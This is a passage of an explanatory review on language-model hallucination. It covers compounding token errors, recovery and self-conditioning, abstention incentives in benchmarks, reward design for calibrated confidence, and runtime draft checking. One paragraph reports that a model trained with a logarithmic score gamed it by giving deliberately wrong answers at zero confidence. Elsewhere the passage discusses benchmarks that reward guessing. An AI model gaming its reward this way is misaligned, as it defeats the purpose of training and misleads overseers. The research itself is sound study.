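| Answer depends on the patient's current state | 30% | 35% | 75% |

Here the search adds 35 points on the record questions and 5 on the patient questions, while measurement does roughly the reverse. The effect of each tool depends on the type of question, which statisticians call an interaction. Reynolds calls each path by which facts can reach or correct an answer a route, so in his terms this is a route-by-task interaction. If the search improved both sets equally, that would count against his account. It might mean, for example, that any extra text in the prompt makes the model more careful.

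Researchers would also have to confirm that the model used each tool and received the result in time. Otherwise a failure to improve might only mean that the model never ran the search.

A simpler account predicts the same table. Under this account, a search and a blood pressure monitor are both useful because they add relevant information. Finding a guideline doesn't help determine this patient's blood pressure because the guideline doesn't contain that information. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem is closer to this account than to Reynolds's because it counts bits regardless of their source.

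Reynolds accepts that his medical experiment could not separate the two accounts. He proposes another test that holds the amount of information constant by giving two checkers the same evidence. The checkers would be equally accurate when tested alone, but one would share more of the answering model's errors. He expects the more independent checker to correct more errors.

Suppose the model gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, and two checkers each misjudge 20 of the 100. If the first checker misjudges exactly the 20 wrong answers, it approves every answer. If the second checker's mistakes fall evenly across right and wrong answers, it catches 16 of the 20 errors. It also objects to 16 of the 80 right answers, so its overall value depends on how the model responds to mistaken objections.

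An account that counts only the evidence each checker receives predicts no difference between them. A more detailed information account can explain the difference by measuring what each checker's verdict adds to the model's answer. The first checker always approves, so its verdict adds nothing. Reynolds points out that a measure of information broad enough to include every relation between the tools and how the model uses them can fit any result after the fact. Such a measure describes how much usable information the system had but doesn't explain how that information became usable.

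Another of his tests is closer to the question about the mayor. One system gets a saved copy of a record and another gets live access to the same source. The researchers then update the source in only some trials. Only the system with live access should change its answer after an update. This would test the claim that a deployed model needs a current source, though an information account that allows for changes over time makes the same prediction.

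Reynolds therefore wants to test both accounts on new combinations of tools and questions, with their predictions fixed before anyone sees the results. If the information account predicts as well without adjustment, he can no longer claim that his own predicts more. So far he has tried this method of comparison only on simulated data. In one simulation the simpler account was sufficient, and in another, measurements were too noisy for the distinctions between routes to be useful in practice. In a third, his account predicted repairs better but was no more useful for choosing which tool to add.

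## How errors spread or are corrected within one answer

Even without a search, a model gets new input as it answers, because each token it writes becomes part of the text it works from. An early mistake can therefore lead to others, though the model may also correct it later in the answer.

### LeCun's formula

LeCun argues that long answers are bound to go wrong. He pictures all possible answers as a branching tree of tokens in which only some branches are correct. Suppose each new token leaves the correct branches with probability e, independently of the others, and nothing later can repair the mistake. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

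P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

If e is 0.001, a 100-token answer is correct 90% of the time, a 1,000-token answer 37%, and a 5,000-token answer less than 1%.

RLHF can lower e, the chance of an error at each token, but longer answers are still more likely to go wrong. A Japanese web page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), reproduces posts in which LeCun writes that training can reduce e but cannot eliminate the problem. If training cuts e to 0.0001, a 1,000-token answer is correct 90% of the time, but a 10,000-token answer is correct only 37% of the time. LeCun concludes that only a major redesign could fix this, and proposes his planning system instead.

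The same formula also supports a more optimistic reading. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to calculate how many steps a task can have before the chance of success falls to one half, which is ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e). A one-point rise in accuracy per step, from 98% to 99%, doubles that length from 34 steps to 69.

### Uneven and correlated errors

The algebra is right, so whether the argument holds depends on its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: every token has the same error rate, errors are independent, and no error can be undone. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

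The error rate clearly varies between tokens. In "The canal opened in 1869", a model is far more likely to get the year wrong than the word "opened". Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, estimate from other researchers' measurements that only 5–10% of tokens depend heavily on distant context. They treat these as the key tokens and give them a separate error rate. If k of the n tokens are key,

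P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_other)^(n − k).

Concentrating the risk in a few tokens does not by itself make long answers more reliable. If 90 tokens in 1,000 carry all the risk and the average error rate is still 0.001, each of the 90 has an error rate of 1.1%, and the whole answer is correct 37% of the time, as before. The improvement depends on a further hypothesis, that the number of risky tokens, k, grows more slowly than the total number, n. Arbuzov and colleagues have not measured this. The hypothesis is plausible for a long explanation of one event, where later sentences mostly build on facts already given. It fails for a list of mayors, because a list of 200 contains twice as many risky names as a list of 100.

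The assumption that errors are independent also fails, at least on long mechanical tasks. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) gave three reasoning models about 200,000 prompts on tasks such as reversing lists, adding long numbers and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The formula for independent errors fitted the results poorly. Raju and Netrapalli propose that small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, accumulate until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token.

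In a simple case of their formula, accuracy on a task of length c is 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)), where r is a noise rate. The table compares this accuracy with the accuracy under independent errors when both are 50% at length 100.

| Length of task | Independent errors | Accumulating inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 800 | 0.4% | 1.1% |

Accuracy stays high for longer under the second formula, then drops more steeply. It therefore still declines without the assumption that errors are independent. Raju and Netrapalli's formula fitted most of their eight tasks well but failed completely on one.

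### Recovery from errors

Dropping the assumption that errors are permanent makes a bigger difference. Miranda proposes testing a model with two states, on track and off track. At each step, a system that is on track goes off track with probability e, and one that is off track returns with probability r. In the long run the moves in each direction balance. If w is the share of time spent off track, then (1 − w)e = wr, which gives

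w = e/(e + r).

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, w is 0.01/0.21, or about 5%. With no recovery, w would be 100%, because the system would eventually make a mistake and never recover from it. A recovery rate of just 0.01 would lower w to one half. *interwhen* (2026), which adds a verifier to reasoning models, uses the same kind of chain and also finds that long-run success depends on the ratio of the two rates.

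The result is equivalent to w = 1/(1 + r/e). A thermostat with loop gain L leaves a fraction 1/(1 + L) of a disturbance uncorrected, which has the same form with L in place of r/e.

An answer can contain mistakes even when w is low. With e = 0.01, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is still 0.004%. The system makes about as many errors as LeCun would expect, then recovers from most of them. Recovery may be good enough for a long calculation if the reader sees only the result, but someone reading a biography may copy down a false date before reaching the sentence that retracts it.

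Recovery rates also differ between kinds of error. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) includes this difference in its model of agents that run commands. The software catches a command with faulty syntax, but a valid command that does the wrong thing runs with no warning.

LeCun's formula still holds for errors that the model never recovers from. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that it is exact for a single line of reasoning with independent errors and no self-correction. If one in ten of the errors in the example above is permanent, the rate of permanent errors is 0.001 per step, and the chance of avoiding them all for 1,000 steps is again 37%. One such error can ruin a calculation in which each step uses the previous result, but a wrong name in a list of mayors need not affect the other names.

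### A loop through the text

A critic of the open-loop argument can object that generation is already closed-loop, because a model reads its own draft as it writes. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) likewise describes language models as systems that run on their own past outputs. But it also describes hallucination as a drift that develops during this process, so the feedback can make an answer less accurate as well as correct it.

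Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller (2026), in *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI*, illustrate what the loop can do by asking a small Llama 3 model which river flows through the German city of Braunschweig (the Oker). With one sampling setting the model wrote "Ocker", which is not a river, and with another it named the Oste, a real river but the wrong one. With a stricter setting that ruled out unlikely tokens, it named the Oder and then added, in the same sentence, that the Oder does not flow through Braunschweig.

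The model contradicted its own false statement without any outside evidence, though it never found the right river. Fingscheidt and colleagues compare this to dictation, in which a speaker cannot unsay a word but can hear it and add a correction. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) argues that a model cannot roll back an early error once the token is part of the text. The token does stay in the text, but the model can still withdraw the claim in a later sentence.

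In an informal test described in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) gave a Llama 3 model a sentence that named Mark Zuckerberg as the CEO of Apple. The model wrote that this was not true and that he runs Facebook, but on other attempts it continued with the false claim.

In both examples the loop supplied feedback about the text, and the model judged the text using facts stored in its weights. The word "Oder" in the draft made other stored information about the river relevant, but the loop did not measure where the river flows.

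When a fact has changed since training, a model that revises its own draft can make the answer worse. Suppose the draft correctly names a mayor who took office last week. A model trained before the election may replace her name with her predecessor's, because its weights hold outdated information. The model does have a closed loop, as the objection says, but the loop controls the draft's agreement with itself and with the weights rather than with current facts.

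### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Early evidence showed that a model's own draft can stop it from using what it knows. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote questions to which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer, followed by an explanation with at least one more false claim. When shown these claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 87%. The models had made many of these claims to support an answer they had already given.

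Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of past errors directly. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt contained everything the model needed, so missing knowledge could not explain a mistake. Most models got the first step right nearly every time, but even the best model in this test, which had 32 billion parameters, completed 15 turns without an error in less than half of its runs.

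The researchers then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. It also affected models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free. One possible reason is that the models are trained to predict likely text, and text that already contains many mistakes is likely to contain more.

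That task involved no recall of facts. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied long factual answers by models that did not reason before answering. Another language model, with web search, checked each claim. In an 8-billion-parameter model's answers, 23% of claims were unsupported when the previous claim was supported, compared with 65% when the previous claim was unsupported.

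Part of this gap arises because some topics are harder than others. When Chakrabarti looked only at answers with both supported and unsupported claims, the figures were 29% and 50%. An answer can still move from a familiar part of a topic to an obscure one, so the remaining gap does not prove that one error caused the next.

Chakrabarti provides stronger evidence from an intervention. He used a larger model to detect risky points while a smaller model generated an answer, then changed the smaller model's token probabilities at those points to reduce the spread of its disagreement with the larger model. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74%. Some of the improvement might come from the larger model's knowledge, although Chakrabarti held the average disagreement fixed to limit this. He describes the result as an upper limit on what such control could achieve, because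 ordinary use would require a method that works without the larger model.

The 23% and 65% figures can be used in the two-state formula, with each claim as a step. The rate of returning to a supported claim is 35%, where returning means only that the next claim is supported, since the false one usually stays in the answer. The long-run share of unsupported claims is therefore 0.23/(0.23 + 0.35), or 40%, fairly close to the 35% Chakrabarti measured. If errors were independent at the same 40% rate, 0.6% of ten-claim answers would be free of errors. In the two-state chain the figure is almost 6%, because errors cluster in fewer answers.

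On one set of prompts, the share of supported claims rose from 37% for the smallest model in a family to 75% for the largest, so Chakrabarti's abstract is misleading when it says that bigger models are less reliable. The larger models started with far fewer errors, but their errors increased by a larger proportion between the start and end of an answer.

### Models trained to reason at length

A commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, whom Arbuzov and colleagues identify as the writer Gwern, argued early on that models can recover from errors. The commenter pointed out that a model working through a problem in writing can reach a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one. The chance of error therefore rises and then falls, which LeCun's formula does not allow.

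Another commenter defended a different version of LeCun's argument, based on imitation. Human writing rarely contains the kinds of mistakes a model makes, so each mistake leaves the model continuing text that is less like its training data. Similarly, someone who has only watched good drivers has never seen anyone steer back from the edge of the road. The commenter thought that fixing this would require an enormous collection of models' mistakes with corrections, and that such a collection was unlikely ever to exist. The post's author replied that text can be unlike anything a human would write without being false or incoherent.

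Reinforcement learning can automatically produce some examples of mistakes being corrected. The model writes its own attempts, including mistakes, and receives a verifiable reward based on its final answer. An attempt that takes a wrong turn, backtracks and ends correctly can earn the same reward as one that was right throughout, so training can make backtracking more common. Ordinary RLHF can also reward a correction, but only if people prefer the answer that contains it or the reward model scores that answer higher.

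Sinha and colleagues found that the reasoning versions of their models did not self-condition. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites this result and also cites Laban and colleagues (2025), who found that models that went wrong in a conversation did not recover.

The reasoning models in the first experiment may have avoided the old errors without correcting them. Their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, and deleting the history also helped models that did not reason. In control terms, both reasoning and deleting the history weaken the feedback from the model's past output. Asking the non-reasoning models to verify their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

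Reasoning also greatly increased how much the models could do in one turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while some large models that answered directly failed beyond six numbers. If errors were independent and permanent, GPT-5's result would require a rate of about one error per 10,000 steps.

The effect on factual errors is less consistent. In OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT traffic, the reasoning model o3 had almost the same error rate as the older GPT-4o. But o3 made more claims, so the results imply slightly more false claims per response, about 1.1 compared with 1.0 for GPT-4o. The thinking version of GPT-5 made about 0.3 false claims per response, half as many as the main version.

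Training models to reason is therefore not enough to reduce factual errors, although it can accompany a large reduction. Neither these comparisons nor GPT-5.6 Terra's improvement with more reasoning effort isolates the effect of backtracking.

### What rereading can catch

Whether rereading can catch an error depends on what the model can compare its answer with. The table gives examples for a model with no tools.

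| Error in the draft | Available comparison | Can rereading catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| 48 + 37 = 75 | The same sum, worked again | Yes |
| "The treaty has five articles", followed by a list of six | The list | Yes, but the text does not show whether the count or the list is wrong |
| A river named by mistake, when the weights also hold facts that rule it out | Those other facts | Sometimes |
| A false date that the weights give consistently | The same false date | No |
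| A mayor who lost last week's election | The same outdated name | No |

Arbuzov and colleagues draw a similar distinction for majority voting, in which a model answers the same question several times and the system keeps the most common answer. Voting can remove slips in reasoning because they vary between attempts, but a gap in knowledge tends to produce the same error each time.

Taking a majority vote over several attempts makes a model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a calculation on 60% of independent attempts and the same wrong answer on the rest. The majority of five attempts is right 68% of the time. If the model is instead recalling a date, and gives the same false date on 60% of attempts and the right one on the rest, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

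Rereading can also damage correct work. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a condition for when checking each step helps. If p is the share of steps that are right to begin with, checking improves reliability only when

(1 − p) × c × r > p × f × b.

Here c is the chance of catching an error, r the chance of fixing an error once caught, f the chance of wrongly flagging a correct step, and b the chance of making a flagged correct step wrong. The paper applies this arithmetic to a separate verifier, but it also works for a model that reviews its own draft.

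Suppose 95% of the steps in a draft are correct, and the model reviews it, catching 40% of the errors and fixing half of those. The review repairs one step in 100. If the model also wrongly flags 5% of the correct steps and spoils half of those, it damages about 2.4 steps in 100, so the review makes the draft worse. The model catches almost no errors about facts that changed after training, so further rounds of review leave those errors in place and may still spoil correct statements.

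## Knowing when not to answer

A model without a search tool cannot supply a fact that its weights lack, but it can answer "I don't know". A rival to the open-loop explanation is that models state falsehoods because training and tests reward guessing. If so, a model that abstained when unsure would not need an outside check to avoid them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can always abstain.

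### Facts that appear once in training

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) calculated how often a model can be expected to invent facts when it has been trained only to predict text, before any preference training. They considered arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from a rule, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model can learn addition from examples and apply it to new sums, but it can't work out what one person ate from what other people ate.

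A good predictor of text must give some probability to statements it has not seen. Suppose that a fifth of the birthdays in a training set appear there exactly once. By a standard estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about a fifth of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be missing from the training set. A model whose probabilities match the text therefore gives unseen birthdays about a fifth of the probability it assigns to birthdays. It has no way to identify the true ones, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all the unseen birthdays it generates are false.

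Kalai and Vempala turn this into a lower bound:

rate of invented facts ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections.

Calibration here means the match between the probability a model gives to statements and how often such statements occur in text, whereas elsewhere it means the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the bound to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With 100 million training examples and birthdays as the facts, their correction terms total about two percentage points. So if a fifth of the examples are birthdays that appear only once, a perfectly calibrated model will give a false date at least 18% of the time. They also prove that some calibrated model can reduce this rate to about 20%, so the bound is nearly exact.

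Lower bounds for other errors follow from a link between writing and classifying. A language model can serve as a classifier that labels a statement valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. On an equal mix of true statements and random errors, this classifier makes mistakes at some rate, and the model generates errors at roughly twice that rate or more. Misspellings are rare because spelling has patterns that a classifier can learn, but no pattern separates true birthdays from false ones.

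The rare-fact bound does not explain every fabrication. References to books and articles usually appear many times, on authors' web pages and in indexes, yet models have been notorious for making them up. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store them all. They add that this limit would justify consulting a database while the model writes, even one built entirely from the training text. A runtime check could therefore help with such errors without adding any information beyond that text.

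Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala deny that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a list of stored answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else, makes no errors but predicts text poorly. The bound applies to good predictors, and later training can give up some predictive accuracy to reduce errors.

Other proofs that hallucination is inevitable use the theory of computation to show that any model must fail on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) show in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that enough good training data can still make the probability of meeting such an input arbitrarily small. Chatbots' everyday errors therefore need another explanation.

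### Tests that reward guessing

Developers could use later training to teach abstention, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing scores better on average than saying "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, may give it less credit than a fair answer containing factual errors.

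A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026), shows the effect in two OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA, a benchmark of obscure facts.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it makes nearly four times as many errors.

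When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, it answered almost everything and its accuracy rose to 21.8%. It gave about 62 more answers per hundred questions, but only six more were right. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on roughly 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer, so it had some usable information about which of its answers to trust.

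Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimise for benchmark scores when they select data, architectures and algorithms. This is plausible, but their evidence is an incentive argument and a survey of benchmarks, which cannot measure how many errors the incentive causes. GPT-5-mini is a counterexample to any strong version of the claim, since OpenAI released it even though it gives up accuracy to avoid errors.

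### A penalty for wrong answers

Some school exams deal with guessing by deducting points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability p expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying the expected score for answering by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore raises the expected score exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 points, and 90% requires 9. Giving t points for abstaining and none for an error creates the same incentive.

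Suppose a model has 100 questions to answer. It is 95% confident in each of 60 answers and 30% confident in each of the other 40, and both figures are accurate. If it answers everything, it will get 57 + 12 = 69 right on average.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 69 | 31 | 0 | 69 | −24 |
| Abstain below 75% confidence | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 48 |

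Abstaining removes 28 of the 31 errors and loses 12 right answers. No evidence about the world enters at any point.

The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise decline to answer. They call a model's ability to adjust correctly to every stated threshold behavioural calibration. Testers can measure it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds.

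The 2026 paper uses a simple method to show that current tests give models a different reason to abstain less. The system generates two answers to a SimpleQA question and abstains unless the same model judges them consistent. The table gives the results when the question mentions no penalty.

| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
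| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

Errors fell for all four models, by about two-thirds for three of them. But using the method would lower every model's rank on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

Stating the penalty also helped, but not enough. With a penalty of 1, all four models scored higher when told about it than when not. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, each model scored below zero without the consistency method, so it would have done better to answer "I don't know" to every question. The models still answered when their chance of being right was well below the threshold.

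### Schulman's case for reinforcement learning

In April 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a talk that reinforcement learning can teach a model to act on its own uncertainty. One of his examples, as The Decoder reported, was a training question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". Imitating this answer teaches a model to report what it has stored if its weights already contain the title, but to guess if they don't. An example answer of "I don't know" teaches a model that does have the fact to withhold it. The people who write the examples cannot see which facts the weights contain.

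Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model writes its own attempts. Answers given with low internal confidence are usually wrong and lose reward, while confident ones usually gain it. Training can then teach the model to answer or abstain based on its internal confidence, without anyone having to list what it has learned. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument and proposed a high reward for right answers, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for wrong answers.

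RLHF supplies such a scale only by accident. In the mayor example, the reward model fitted to the informed labeller gave 1.5 to the right name, 0.5 to "I don't know" and 0 to the wrong name. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is 1.5p, so guessing is better than "I don't know" whenever p exceeds one third. The labeller who liked confidence preferred even a wrong name to "I don't know", which makes guessing worthwhile at any p. The gaps between the rewards also come from how consistently people choose one answer over another, which need not reflect how much harm an error would do. Schulman acknowledged much of this, noting that a reward model trained on rankings gives no effective signal of how much more correct one answer is than another, and that labellers often lack the information to check a claim.

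Readers of Goldberg's post objected that InstructGPT made up more information after RLHF than after supervised training. That is true, but in those tests the prompt contained the facts, and Goldberg had limited his argument to questions that a model must answer from memory. InstructGPT's gain on TruthfulQA is closer to that case. Neither result tests abstention directly. Goldberg's claim that the argument "provably holds" is too strong, because the argument depends on a reward that detects false answers and a model that sometimes abstains during training.

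### Calibration before and after RLHF

A confidence threshold is only as reliable as the model's confidence estimates. In the 100-question example, suppose the 60 answers the model gives with 95% confidence are right only 70% of the time. The model then gets 42 right and 18 wrong. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, it scores −12, which is lower than the 0 it would score by answering nothing.

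The best-known evidence that RLHF can damage calibration is a pair of charts from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which Kalai and Vempala reprint. Before reinforcement learning, the probability the model gave to an option on a multiple-choice exam closely matched how often such options were right. After it, the match was clearly worse. The charts show calibration in the ordinary sense, which differs from the sense used in Kalai and Vempala's theorem, so they illustrate the theorem but don't test it.

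The formula for the ideal policy suggests one reason a trained model's probabilities can overstate how often it is right. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 60% and option B 40%, and their average rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. With β, the weight on the KL penalty, at 0.05, training multiplies the odds of A by e^4, or about 55, so the model now chooses A 99% of the time. A is still right in only 60% of such cases, so the model's probability now reflects which option to choose rather than how likely that option is to be true.

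Developers can often repair this kind of miscalibration afterwards. If answers that a model gives with 99% probability are right 60% of the time, software can report 60% instead. This requires test questions with known answers, and it works only while users' questions resemble them. The GPT-4 charts are also out of date, because they describe one model from 2023 and developers have since begun to train directly for abstention and accurate confidence.

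### Training for abstention

Verifiable rewards can have the same flaw as benchmarks if they reward only right answers. *TIAR* (2026), which presents a method for teaching abstention, points out that this trains a model to be a good test-taker. The simplest change is to also reward "I don't know".

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer or an expression of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. A model could get full reward by never answering, but the KL penalty discourages this. The ideal policy multiplies the starting probabilities of right answers and "I don't know" by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same while wrong answers become less likely. In the mayor example, the starting probabilities were 0.3 right, 0.5 wrong and 0.2 "I don't know", and with a small β they become about 0.6, 0 and 0.4. On a question where the starting model gives the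 right answer 1% of the time and abstains 2% of the time, the trained model abstains two-thirds of the time.

After this training, Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that had rarely abstained, declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of facts about particular people, places and works. It declined 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% of its previous value. The change appeared in more than one subject, but two test sets are weak evidence of how widely it would generalize.

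In another experiment, the effect of rewarding abstention depended on the model. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. At a reward of 0.3, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 41.0% of questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% of all questions. It answered the remaining 48.7% correctly, or about five in six of those it attempted. At the same reward, a 2-billion-parameter Granite model abstained on every question.

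The Granite model's results at lower rewards may explain why. When the reward for abstaining rose from −0.5 to −0.25, its abstentions rose from none to 7%, while right answers fell from 49.1% to 46.4% and wrong ones from 50.8% to 46.4%. It dropped about three right answers for every five wrong ones. Abstaining at random would have removed about as many right answers as wrong ones, so the model was only somewhat better than chance at choosing which to drop. A model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones has the same confidence in all of them, so any threshold leads it to answer everything or nothing.

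The same training did not reduce errors on open-ended questions. The models initially answered "I don't know" so rarely that reinforcement learning had too few instances to reward. Goldberg had predicted this problem in 2023 and suggested first training models on some examples of abstaining.

A model can also start abstaining too early and never stop, so a scoring rule may have the right optimum and still be hard to train on. *KARL* (2026) describes this under a reward of 1 for right answers, 0 for abstaining and −1 for wrong ones. Suppose the algorithm samples eight attempts at each question and reinforces those that beat the group's average. If the model is right a quarter of the time when it answers, answering earns −0.5 on average, so abstaining earns more. Once all eight attempts are abstentions, they earn identical rewards and the model learns nothing more from that question, even if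 it could have learned to answer it. *KARL* ties the reward to an estimate of what the model can answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a theory of this collapse and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

Agents that can search still need to abstain sometimes, because a search can fail and ordinary grading still scores a guess higher than admitting the failure. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a base reward of 1 − p for abstaining, where p is the agent's estimated chance of success on that question. At p = 0.7, answering earns 0.7 on average and abstaining earns 0.3. These figures swap at p = 0.3, and abstaining earns more whenever p is below one half. A further adjustment during training corrects agents that abstain too often or too rarely.

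### Training for accurate confidence

Instead of choosing between an answer and silence, a model can give its answer with a stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Damani and colleagues, trains a model to do this with the reward

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts.

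If the answer is right with probability p and the model states confidence q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This is smallest when q equals p, where it is p(1 − p). The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. If it has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% gives an expected reward of 0.09, while stating 95% gives −0.33.

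A logarithmic score also favours honest confidence, but its penalty has no upper limit. At p = 0.3, an honest answer earns about −0.31 on average, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0. In a toy task, a model trained with the logarithmic score learned to give such deliberately wrong answers, so its accuracy and calibration error were both zero. With the Brier score, the model reached 34.4% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.02, meaning that its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about two percentage points on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the Brier score's fixed range of 0 to 1.

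A well-calibrated model can still make many false statements, as Kalai and colleagues point out. A model that is always wrong and always reports zero confidence is perfectly calibrated. Stated confidence prevents errors only if a rule withholds low-confidence answers or a reader heeds the warning.

### What a confidence threshold compares

A rule that withholds answers below 75% confidence has the parts of a control loop. The model's confidence is the sensor reading, the threshold is the setpoint and abstaining is the action. The loop runs when the model answers, so the claim that a deployed model can make no comparison at all is wrong. But the loop measures only confidence, so it prevents factual errors only to the extent that confidence tracks whether the answers are correct.

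A confidence threshold does not stop errors that the model makes with high confidence. If the training text often repeats the wrong year for a treaty, the model may give that year with 95% confidence, and the error and the confidence come from the same weights. The threshold also misses answers that are wrong because the facts have changed. In the 100-question example, suppose five of the 60 confident answers name officials who have since left office. The model now gives about 52 right answers and 8 wrong ones, instead of 57 and 3. The threshold stops none of the new errors because the model's confidence is the same as before.

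A defender of abstention can reply that a good model would allow for change. If the prompt gives today's date, the model can infer that an election has probably taken place and lower its confidence. Across 100 councils like the one that keeps its sitting mayor 65% of the time, a model that always names the old mayor is right 65 times and wrong 35 times. With a threshold of 75%, it gives no answer for any of them, avoiding 35 errors but losing 65 right answers. It could instead state who was mayor when its training ended, which is true in all 100 cases but leaves the user to find out whether that person is still in office.

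This reply works for changes that a model can expect. But suppose 100 towns elected mayors shortly before training ended, and three of those mayors have since resigned unexpectedly. A model that is 97% confident in each name is perfectly calibrated, but depending on its threshold for answering, it will either give all 100 names, including the three wrong ones, or give none. To tell the three towns from the others, the system needs current evidence about them.

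## Checking a draft before it is released

A runtime check can supply the current evidence that a confidence threshold lacks. The model writes a draft, and the system compares it with evidence before the user sees it. This tests the text the model wrote, which may not reflect the results of a search made beforehand.

### From a draft to a decision

Suppose a chatbot drafts the sentence "The mayor is Jane Hill, a former teacher who took office in 2022." A full check has four steps:

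1. Extract the claims. Software, usually a language model, splits the sentence into her name, her former job and the year she took office.
2. Obtain evidence. The system searches the town's website for each claim.
3. Compare. The system marks each claim as supported, contradicted or neither.
4. Release, revise or withhold. If the website names someone else, the system can change the name, drop the sentence or tell the user that it could not confirm the answer.

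A revised sentence makes new claims, so a careful system checks it again. The system also needs a rule for claims it can't find evidence for. If the website doesn't mention that Hill was a teacher, a system that deletes unsupported claims would remove a true detail, while one that keeps them would also keep an invented career.

Extraction and comparison can go wrong even when the evidence is good. To get labelled examples of unsupported text, *COMPASS* used a Gemini model to mark up to five unsupported passages in each answer. The model's labels matched human judgements on 93 of 100 sampled passages.

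### Evidence when nobody has the right answer

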